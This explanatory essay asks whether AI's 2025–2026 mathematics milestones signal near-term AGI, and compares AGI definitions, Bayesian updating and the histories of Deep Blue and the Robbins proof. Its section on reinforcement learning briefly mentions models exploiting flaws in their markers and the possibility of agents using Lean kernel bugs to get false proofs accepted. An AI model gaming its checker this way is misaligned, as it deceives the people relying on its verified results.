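# Are rapid gains in AI mathematics evidence that AGI is near?

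## What is being asked, and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. People disagree about how far off it is, and much of the recent argument has been about mathematics. The milestones go back seventy years. A program proved theorems of elementary logic in 1956, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Language models improved on a series of mathematics benchmarks from 2021 onwards, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Results then came faster. By the dates in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an OpenAI model settled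 the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 results at once in October, and on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

The question is whether this run of successes shows that AGI is near, meaning within about five years. The answer also depends on how AGI is defined and on how likely the successes would have been if AGI were a long way off.

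### Rival definitions

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived in the form of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported the post and said that the AI critic Gary Marcus had asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim, since Nvidia's chips had trained the model. Marcus also objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Because Huang had not defined AGI, nobody could test his claim. ARC Prize, the foundation whose benchmark was used to support the claim, said it was not claiming AGI. It had published two scores for Astra: 99.9% inside OpenAI's own harness (the software that feeds a model its task and manages its attempts) and 62.7% inside the foundation's standard one (The Next Web, 2026).

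OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Very little paid work is pure mathematics, so a machine that could do everything a number theorist does would still cover very little of that work. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined economic value. They add that legal or social barriers might keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. OpenAI's new principles focus less on a future AGI and more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

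Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold for AGI with a grid, "Levels of AGI", that classifies systems by generality (narrow or general) and performance. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A general system earns a level only by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are therefore Exceptional but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as general but only Emerging, and gave mathematics as one example of what they did at that level. They match most older definitions of AGI to "Competent AGI", which is also close to the everyday meaning given at the start, and place OpenAI's definition two levels higher,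 at Exceptional. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still rated AI as Emerging.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the testing of human intelligence instead. For them an AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and give each ability a weight of 10%. A system with 100% is an AGI. Their scores for two OpenAI models were these:

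| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

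GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. The tests cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus at the level of an educated adult, and more advanced work earns no extra points. So no mathematical milestone since October 2025, including the Riemann proof, has raised this score. Poor memory, above all the inability to store new experience, is the main thing holding down the total. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against trusting the total too much, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

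Other researchers have found gaps in this scheme. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI definitions, credits the scheme with fixing the ten domains in advance, so that a system cannot pass by excelling at a few favourable ones. But it finds the scheme unclear about whether an AGI must act on its own or only answer prompts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, argues more broadly that existing measures miss part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

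Whether the Riemann proof is evidence that AGI is near depends on the definition of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGIs because of their range, and on that view AGI is already here. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the proof covers only a small part of economic work, and Alpöge's guidance counts against it because the charter requires autonomy. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, rests much of the case against AGI on the argument that an AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the process. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so the guidance matters less under their definition, but the proof still improves performance on only one task among many. The proof does not change Hendrycks and colleagues' score.

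### A part, a sign or a means

Mathematics is a small part of general intelligence on all these definitions. If that were its only connection to AGI, the events of 2026 would hardly matter to the question. People who found the Riemann proof alarming had a different connection in mind.

They took it as a *sign* that a general method works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, wrote that the methods behind the proof should extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test" (reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams describes the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence does not reach far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding, and that models that can solve the hardest mathematical problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views differ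 on how much cognitive work anyone can "definitely test", and on whether training on that work also improves performance on other work, an effect called transfer.

Mathematical skill could also be a *means* to AGI, by speeding up AI research. Yudkowsky included "make AI better at making AI" among the things one can test. Williams notes that proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimization that makes models more capable, though he adds that nobody knows whether faster progress will follow. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* forecasts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years. This route does not need transfer, because a system that is bad at unrelated tasks could still help design a successor that is good at them. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research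 and development without people, and say that Recursive AI could come before or after AGI. The weakness of the argument is that AI research involves more than mathematics. Someone has to decide which experiments deserve scarce computing power, and the experiments take time however clever their designer is.

The same observation can therefore have different implications for the two indirect routes. For example, a model that proves theorems but cannot remember yesterday's instructions is evidence against a general method, but does not rule out the research route.

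### Answers, proofs and Lean

Both indirect routes depend on how the models became good at mathematics, and for that it helps to know what a machine can mark.

Many contest and benchmark problems ask for a final answer, usually a number, which a program checks against an answer key. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning, or from a pattern that happened to hold in that case. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1681, which is 41 × 41. A proof is a chain of steps from accepted facts that covers every case. Research mathematics consists largely of proofs, and until recently checking one took one or more experts, sometimes for months.

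Lean is a programming language in which one can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. The Lean website gives a small example, the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The code first states that for every n greater than 1 there exists a k such that k is prime and k divides n. It then gives the proof. Either n is prime and is its own prime factor, or some smaller number greater than 1 divides it. That smaller number has a prime factor by the same theorem, and this factor also divides n. Lean accepts the code only if each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results, so it rejects a proof with a gap even if a human reader would accept it.

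People used to do all this by hand. Quanta Magazine (2021) described how Peter Scholze, who had written a proof so convoluted that he might have missed something, asked the Lean enthusiast Kevin Buzzard whether it could be typed into Lean. Such work took enormous labour. The software engineer Adam Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the team behind seL4, a piece of operating-system software that has been proved correct, spent about ten times as long on proving as on designing and building. Language models now do much of that work. Langley explains that it suits them because, once the statement is right, in theory only the existence of the proof matters. Nobody has to read the machine's proof to know that the theorem is true.

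The phrase "checked in Lean" still needs some care. Of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had none, because of a sign error. For the others the code is strong evidence only after some tests, which in mid-November nobody had yet run systematically on that release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four such tests:

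- The formal statement must say what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
- The code must compile without errors.
- The theorem it proves must be that statement and not a lookalike.
- Several independent checkers must accept the proof.

The Riemann proof passed all four.

The last test matters because checkers are programs too. Lean relies on a small trusted component, the kernel, which must approve every proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that there was a spike in bugs found in the kernel and in other checkers. Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The guarantee assumes that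 ordinary set theory is consistent, and a compiler bug could still invalidate it, so Lean also ships a version built with a different compiler. This leaves very little doubt that the theorems are true. A Lean file doesn't show how much a person contributed or whether the same system could do anything else.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Cheap marking is useful for more than confirming results. It also makes a training method possible. Reinforcement learning means adjusting a system according to rewards for what it does, and for a language model on mathematics a common version goes like this:

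1. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a great deal of text, and collect problems whose solutions a program can mark.
2. The model writes several attempts at a problem, say sixteen, each with its reasoning. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the average mark. If four attempts out of sixteen were right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
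5. The algorithm changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the word choices in the attempts with positive scores become more probable and those in the others less so. Then it moves on to new problems, many thousands of times.

The model isn't shown how to solve the problems, so it can find methods that no person has written down, provided it sometimes succeeds. If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from it, so developers need problems at the edge of its ability. When only the final answer is graded, a lucky guess after muddled reasoning earns the same reward as a sound argument. Lean largely avoids this because it checks every step. It also needs no answer key, so any precisely stated claim can serve as an exercise, even one that no human has proved.

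The method works only as well as the marker. A model trained this way may learn to exploit flaws in the marker instead of doing the task, and in 2026 some people wondered whether AI agents would exploit kernel bugs to get false proofs accepted. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. Good markers are harder to find outside mathematics and programming. No program can easily judge whether a wedding plan is good or whether a company should enter a new market, and the outcome may not be known for months. Developers can use people or other models as graders, but their grades are noisier and easier to game.

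Another possible explanation for the early milestones in mathematics is that the field has unusually good ways to check answers. If so, success there is less informative about work that lacks them.

### How much a milestone should change an estimate

Probability theory has a rule for weighing the two explanations. Write the odds of a hypothesis as the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then:

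*odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds of the hypothesis before the observation are usually called the prior odds, and the odds after it are called the posterior odds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a 20% probability to AGI being near, so the prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A milestone then occurs that had a probability of 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.3 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 2. The posterior odds are 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. That is a real increase, but the person should still think AGI is probably not near. If the milestone had been almost as likely if AGI were not near, with a ratio of 1.1, the odds would rise only to 0.275 and the probability to 22%.

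The size of the update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on how surprising the milestone was. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same ratio of 2 as 0.6 and 0.3, and a result that had a 1% chance under either hypothesis should leave the estimate unchanged. The rule also implies that a success should raise the estimate only if a failure would have lowered it. In the first example, had the milestone not occurred, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.7 and the estimate would have dropped from 20% to 12.5%.

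When several milestones occur in a row, one success can make the next more likely, so the later ones may be weaker evidence. Suppose a second milestone follows, also with a ratio of 2 when considered alone. If the two were independent within each hypothesis, multiplying again would give odds of 1, or 50%. But when both come from the same method, the first clearly makes the second more likely. Once the method has solved one hard problem, the next may be 90% likely if AGI is near and 80% likely if it is not. The ratio for the second milestone is then 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds from 0.5 to about 0.56 and the probability to 36%. The successes of 2026 depend on one another in this way, at least in part. Alpöge's own timeline of the Riemann proof, as Mowshowitz reports it, begins with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. A success at something quite unlike mathematics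 would be harder to predict from the earlier ones and could move the estimate further.

It also matters who picked the problem, and when. If companies try their models on hundreds of open questions and announce the ones they solve, "AI has solved a famous problem" is a likely headline whether or not AGI is near. Yudkowsky concedes that one could reasonably ask whether the earlier results came from problems that happened to suit AI, but argues that the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. That is a fair point about selection, but it does not establish how much more likely the result is if AGI is near than if it is not, since people can name the wrong sign in advance.

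### The AI effect

After Deep Blue won, many people stopped thinking of chess as a test of general intelligence. This habit of no longer counting a task once a machine can do it is called the AI effect. Hendrycks and colleagues open their paper with a version of it, saying that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as specialized systems master tasks that seemed to require human intellect.

The habit can be plain bias, because no evidence could ever count if every success is judged afterwards to have needed no intelligence. But it can also be learning. People had guessed that only a generally intelligent machine could play great chess, so when a machine with no other abilities did it, they were right to give chess less weight. One test is whether the reason for discounting a success would have been just as good before the machine succeeded. "It only works where answers are easy to check" passes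 this test, because anyone can apply it to tasks that machines have not yet done.

In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks for judging whether an AI was general, including turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Alpöge and Claude formalized the arguments of the Riemann proof, and Marcus wrote two days after the proof's release that AGI had not arrived. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, arguing that several requirements in a later bet look more like superintelligence than AGI. The charge is weaker when applied to Marcus's response to the Riemann proof, because the five tasks also included understanding a film and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, and Morris and colleagues had doubted in 2023 that passing all five would be enough.

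## Chess and early theorem provers, 1956 to 1997

### The Logic Theorist and the ten-year predictions

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems of elementary logic. They tried it on the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems and found a better proof of theorem 2.85 than the one in the book, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Russell was delighted, and replied that he wished he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand" (quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010)). The Journal of Symbolic Logic declined a short article that listed the program as a co-author,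 according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

In words, theorem 2.85 is that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. If p is true, the conclusion holds at once. If p is false, "p or q" amounts to q and "p or r" amounts to r, so the assumption and the conclusion are the same statement. A machine can settle any theorem in the chapter by checking cases this way, so the program's inventors cared more about its method than about the theorems. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, the 1956 report that introduced the program, Newell and Simon contrasted the systematic algorithms of ordinary computing with their own heuristics, rules of thumb similar to those people use to solve problems. If these heuristics captured part of human thinking, later programs might capture more of it.

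In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of an address Simon gave on 14 November 1957, Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. They predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it (*Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*), and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The other two predictions concerned music and psychology. Simon and Newell also came close to predicting AGI when they wrote that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive" with the range of the human mind (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

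The chess prediction came true on 11 May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. The best candidate for the predicted theorem is the Robbins conjecture about the axioms of logic, which a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved in October 1996. Each took about forty years instead of the predicted ten. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

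The reasons behind the predictions had held up less well than the predictions themselves. An early chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old beginner, a loss that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus publicized widely. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent decades after the first burst of work on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept such programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. In a 1996 New York Times article, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Simon admitted he had been wrong about how machines would catch up at chess. He had expected them to rely on selectivity, meaning a sense of which few moves deserve attention, but they relied on brute force. A champion that chose its moves as people do would have been some evidence for Simon and Newell's larger hope, but a victory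 by brute force was much weaker evidence.

### From chess to general intelligence

Many of the field's founders hoped that work on chess would help solve other problems. Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described how to program a computer to play chess, thought the problem might help researchers attack others "of greater significance" (quoted in Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), treating chess as a creative activity on a level with composing music or writing literature. He speculated that a program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence and be able to do more than play chess.

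Kasparov drew the same connection in 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors in a two-game match. He said that a computer that could beat the world champion could also read the best books, "write the best plays" and know everything about history, literature and people. He meant this as a reason why no computer would ever beat the world champion. Deep Blue later did so although it could only play chess, which showed that the connection was wrong.

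Both arguments assume that there is no narrower way to play chess at that level. The way people play makes this plausible, but it doesn't show whether a machine must play the same way. In 1938 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud, and found that grandmasters did not examine more possibilities than the players just below them. The grandmasters went straight to the good ones, using what they knew from earlier games. That kind of judgement seems as if it should be useful outside chess too.

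The assumption has a large effect on the likelihood ratio. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone in 1989 gave AGI a 1% chance of being near, and thought a machine chess champion was 50% likely if AGI was near but only 1% likely if it was not. The ratio is 50, so a machine champion would raise the estimate from 1% to 34%. But if there was a narrower route and engineers were already well along it, a champion might be 45% likely even if AGI was not near. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the estimate stays at roughly 1%. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about how else a machine could become champion.

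There was evidence about that guess long before 1997. Shannon had distinguished programs that examine every continuation to a fixed depth from those that examine only a few promising ones. Early programmers mostly chose the selective approach because their computers were slow. Then, in the 1960s, an exhaustive program from Moscow beat a selective one from MIT in a nine-month correspondence match. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, credits Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s, with first showing that hardware speed might be the more fruitful approach. Hofstadter's book appeared at about the same time. By 1988 Deep Thought, an ancestor of Deep Blue, was playing at grandmaster level. None of these programs had become better at tasks such as writing plays, which would be surprising if top-level chess required general intelligence.

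### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, the opponent has about 35 replies to each, and so on, forming a tree of possible games. A computer that could follow every branch to the end of the game would play perfectly, but the tree is far too large. Deep Blue followed the branches to a limited depth, scored each position it reached there, and worked backwards from those scores to choose a move.

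For example, suppose the machine has two moves, A and B, and looks only one reply ahead. If it plays A, the opponent can choose between positions that score +1 and 0 for the machine. If it plays B, the choice is between −2 and +3. The opponent will pick the position that is worse for the machine, so A is worth 0 and B is worth −2. The machine plays A, even though B could lead to the best position. Programmers call this procedure minimax. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning reduces the work. Once the program has scored A at 0, it can reject B as soon as it finds the −2, without looking at the other reply.

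Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces the work of a deep search. Chess programmers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. With 35 moves available at each ply, a 12-ply search has 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, final positions, and examining them all at 200 million a second would take more than 500 years. If the program always tries the best move first, pruning cuts the number to about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, which takes 18 seconds, though no program orders its moves that well. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), an account of the machine by its builders, gives an average depth of 12.2 plies for a three-minute search. Along forcing lines, where one side has hardly any choice, the search went to about 40 plies.

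Deep Blue got its speed from 480 chess chips that Hsu designed, which were attached to the 30 processors of an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer. The processors searched the upper part of the tree in software and left the last few plies to the chips, each of which could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Most newspapers gave the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second, which was typical of quiet positions. The speed fell to about 100 million when there were many threats on the board, and it averaged 126 million over all searches longer than a minute in the 1997 match.

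The scores came from an evaluation function that could detect about 8,000 features of a position. The team created and weighted most of these features by hand, with advice from grandmasters. For example, a rook scored higher on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in the way than on one blocked by an enemy pawn, and lower still if another piece guarded that pawn. A rook behind a pawn that might soon capture something, and so move out of the way, got about half the value of an open file.

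Campbell and colleagues write that this last rule was critical in the second game of the match, the game that unsettled Kasparov. He had offered a pawn that computers usually take at once. Deep Blue did not take it and continued its attack. Kasparov later suspected that a person had intervened, but there was no real evidence of that. A deep search and rules of this kind were enough to produce moves that the world champion took for human strategy.

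### Why so little of it carried over

Nearly everything in this description is specific to chess. The circuit that generated moves was an eight-by-eight array, like a chessboard. The features were about rooks, pawns and kings. The opening book of about 4,000 positions and the database of 700,000 games are no use for anything else. Once a chip was finished, the team could change the weight of an existing feature but could not add a new one. The machine learned very little on its own. An automated tool corrected the weights for pawns sheltering the king, but mostly people studied Deep Blue's bad moves and decided what to change. Someone who wanted a program for another task would have had to start again with other experts.

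The ideas behind Deep Blue, tree search and parallel computing, are more general, but they are older than the machine and work well only under certain conditions. For tree search, the possible moves and their exact results must be known, and the moves must be few enough to search deeply. Everyday decisions rarely meet the first two conditions, and the board game Go, with up to 361 moves in a position, makes deep search difficult. David Stork, a researcher in pattern recognition, told Hoekenga in 2007 that brute force fails on the problems people generally feel are crucial to human intelligence, such as vision. He thought parallel machines were good for problems that split into separate pieces, such as simulating airflow around an aircraft.

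Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata expected more. Their half of Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, argues that knowledge, not speed, explained most of the machine's improvement between the 1996 and 1997 matches. They estimated that pruning left four or five moves to examine at each ply, so the doubling of Deep Blue's speed would have added at most half a ply to its search. Yet every grandmaster who watched saw a change in how it played. Campbell and colleagues later confirmed the main point, reporting that after the 1996 match they had judged the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function.

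Simon and Munakata also listed promising applications for AI methods, from molecular dynamics to financial risk. They were right about the cause of the result, but that cause was the chess knowledge the team had added, so the result was no easier to apply to other fields. Their advice that machines should learn patterns for themselves, from published games and from their own analysis, has held up better than the list. They argued that people could not go on programming the patterns in by hand. The day after the match, the philosopher Michael Lockwood made a similar point in *Man v machine* (1997). He called much of the AI of the time "artificial stupidity" performed very fast, but expected neural networks to lead to chess programs that played more like people and learned from their mistakes. AlphaGo's successors later learned chess this way.

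### What people made of the match

Hofstadter had given up the claim about chess before any machine won a match. Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, by 4–2, but his loss in the opening game was enough to change Hofstadter's mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the New York Times. He now believed one could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He was right to drop the claim, and unusually frank about it, but he made the same kind of argument about music and literature, saying in the same interview that they were different because they required a soul. He was again ruling out a narrower route to a skill without saying how one could know that none existed.

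The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Commentators kept objecting that the machine only searched "blindly". McDermott answered that any explanation of intelligence has to end in parts that are not themselves intelligent, as neurons presumably are not. Suppose a grandmaster's skill consists largely of comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. When a person does this, we call it insight because the right position just comes to mind, but if we watched a computer check all 10,000, the process would look as blind as Deep Blue's search.

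McDermott criticised Deep Blue for its narrowness. It could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won, so he called it only "a little bit" intelligent. This is the most useful interpretation from that week for judging later milestones, because one can test for narrowness by giving a system another task, but can infer little about its other abilities from whether its process looks mindless from the inside. Ten years later, Hoekenga observed that no computer could yet do the other things on Kasparov's list.

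Others argued about whether to call what Deep Blue did "thinking". Simon said it was, since Deep Blue combined brute force with some ability to recognise and discard useless lines. The philosopher John Searle disagreed and compared the machine to a pocket calculator. He argued that a computer is not conscious and doesn't worry about its next move, which may be true but doesn't help predict which tasks computers will master. He also argued that chess is a game of perfect information, in which every position has a best move, "not like football or war". This second argument implies that success at chess will not extend to situations where important facts are hidden, and for Deep Blue it did not.

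IBM played down the achievement, and its website answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Korf, in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, suggested that IBM had taken AI to mean the simulation of human thinking. By the usual definition the answer was plainly yes, because alpha-beta search with a heuristic evaluation is one of the oldest techniques in the field. Korf thought the name "AI" had become an embarrassment, partly because researchers had been promising a chess champion within ten years almost continuously since about 1960. He worried that if researchers in every successful branch stopped using the name, only failures and untried ideas would still be called AI. IBM's denial is an example of the AI effect in company publicity. Korf told Hoekenga in 2007 that he had become more relaxed about the effect and now saw the splitting into subfields as natural.

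John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was disappointed for another reason. A Russian mathematician had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." In his view, programmers had discarded the mechanisms worth studying once raw speed won more tournaments. People use these mechanisms when they consider only a few moves, reject a move because it resembles one that failed in a similar position, and divide the board into regions that they analyse separately. McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares, where he thought people would play almost as well as before but programs could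 no longer search deeply.

McCarthy blamed the weakness of Go programs on the same omission, and for almost two decades more powerful hardware did not make them champions. He was right that the chess method would not be enough for Go. His proposed remedy is less clearly right, since the programs that finally succeeded did so by learning rather than by using a method someone had worked out for dividing up the board.

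The journalist William Saletan (1997) collected twenty reactions for Slate and ranked them by sophistication. He considered the crudest to be that computers were conquering us. Next came the view that Deep Blue was a fancy calculator, followed by the reply that it had shown finesse and coherent strategy. The response to that was that a printout had shown the machine found an admired quiet move in game two by looking further ahead. The eleventh reaction was that chess is a poor test of intelligence, which Saletan regarded as the mark of an intelligent commentator. Many people reached this view only after the match, but it was more than the AI effect, because chess had always had a small board, exact rules and a single goal, and Searle had given similar grounds the year before.

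Saletan's fifteenth entry was that intelligence is a poor test of superiority. Telephone operators were more intelligent than computers, but AT&T had still used computers to eliminate 85% of their jobs. A machine with narrow abilities can put people out of work, so a milestone may matter a great deal for the economy and still be weak evidence that AGI is near.

Deep Blue brought none of the dangers that alarmed commentators predicted. In the Weekly Standard, the columnist Charles Krauthammer had called its victory "the lightning flash that shows us the terrors to come". Yet some of the people who correctly saw how little the match showed also made poor predictions. Van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, distinguished formal intelligence, which is enough where everything relevant is well defined, from the common sense needed to hold a conversation or do the weekly shopping. He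 called chess "the easy problem" and thought common sense might well take centuries. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said nobody knew how to make a machine understand a simple children's story, and gave "Why did Jane do that?" as a question no computer could answer intelligently (MIT News' *Here & There*). By 2023, chatbots were routinely answering such questions. McDermott had foreseen no big breakthroughs either, and described neural networks as one more technique that worked some of the time.

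These errors do not make Deep Blue a sign of AGI, because almost nothing in chatbots comes from it. But the match did not show that AGI was very far away either.

### The Robbins conjecture

Seven months before Kasparov's defeat, a computer had proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years. It concerns Boolean algebra, the rules that govern "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all of these rules. Two of them say that the order and the grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. Herbert Robbins then proposed a simpler replacement for the third. With + for "or" and n for "not", it reads:

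*n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x*

This equation is true in ordinary logic. The first inner part, n(x + y), covers the cases where x and y are both false. The second covers those where x is false and y is true. Together they cover all the cases where x is false, so the outer "not" gives x. Nobody could prove the converse, that every other rule of Boolean algebra follows from this equation and the two simple ones. Robbins and Huntington tried and failed, as did the logician Alfred Tarski, who also gave the problem to students.

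People did part of the work before the program ran. Around 1980 Steve Winker, at the suggestion of the Argonne mathematician Larry Wos, began looking for extra conditions that would settle the question if proved. Winker proved by hand, with some help from computer searches, that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). In October 1996 William McCune gave the remaining step to EQP, a program he had written for reasoning about equations. EQP started from the Robbins equation and the assumption that no such pair exists, then derived new equations by substituting equal expressions until it reached a contradiction. This took about eight days on one RS/6000 processor. McCune then used a second program to produce a more detailed proof, which a separate proof checker accepted.

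As with chess, the difficulty was the number of possibilities, and much of the skill lay in avoiding them. The earliest theorem provers drew every conclusion they could from their starting facts and were overwhelmed by irrelevant ones. According to Obermiller's (1997) profile of Wos in the University of Chicago Magazine, Wos introduced two remedies. The program should prefer simple expressions, and every conclusion it draws should use something specific to the problem, not just general facts.

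The press presented the result as reasoning. "It's a sign of power, of reasoning power," Wos told the New York Times. Obermiller's profile begins with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, mentions that some people said the machine behind the proof had "creatively solved" the problem, and reports Wos's opinion that the result was a far bigger deal than beating chess masters. McCune was more sober. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, he objected to the newspaper's statement that computers had previously proved only easy conjectures, since many of those proofs had been quite difficult. He added that the theorem had a few theoretical applications and no practical ones that he knew of. That leaves some doubt about whether it fulfilled Simon and Newell's prediction of an *important* new theorem. McDermott classed the proof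 with Deep Blue as the product of many small improvements.

Wos did not expect anything like HAL in the near future. But he was willing to bet that automated reasoning would deliver far more than AI, and fairly soon, because it did not try to imitate the human mind. He imagined hand-held "thought processors" that would stop people from scheduling two meetings at once or designing a building without waste disposal.

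As of 2000, all known proofs of the Robbins conjecture were based on EQP's, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, and Veroff (2002), in *Robbins Algebra*, was still working on how to present it. But the method did not fulfill the larger hopes for it. In principle, EQP was much less narrow than Deep Blue, because it could take any problem made up of equations. In practice, the search grew unmanageable on most hard problems, and EQP did best on the kind of algebra for which McCune had tuned it. McCune (1997) wrote in *EQP 0.9 Users' Guide* that the program was "not really meant for wide and general use", but might be just what users needed for a problem about lattices.

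## Go, 2016 to 2017

### The replacement test

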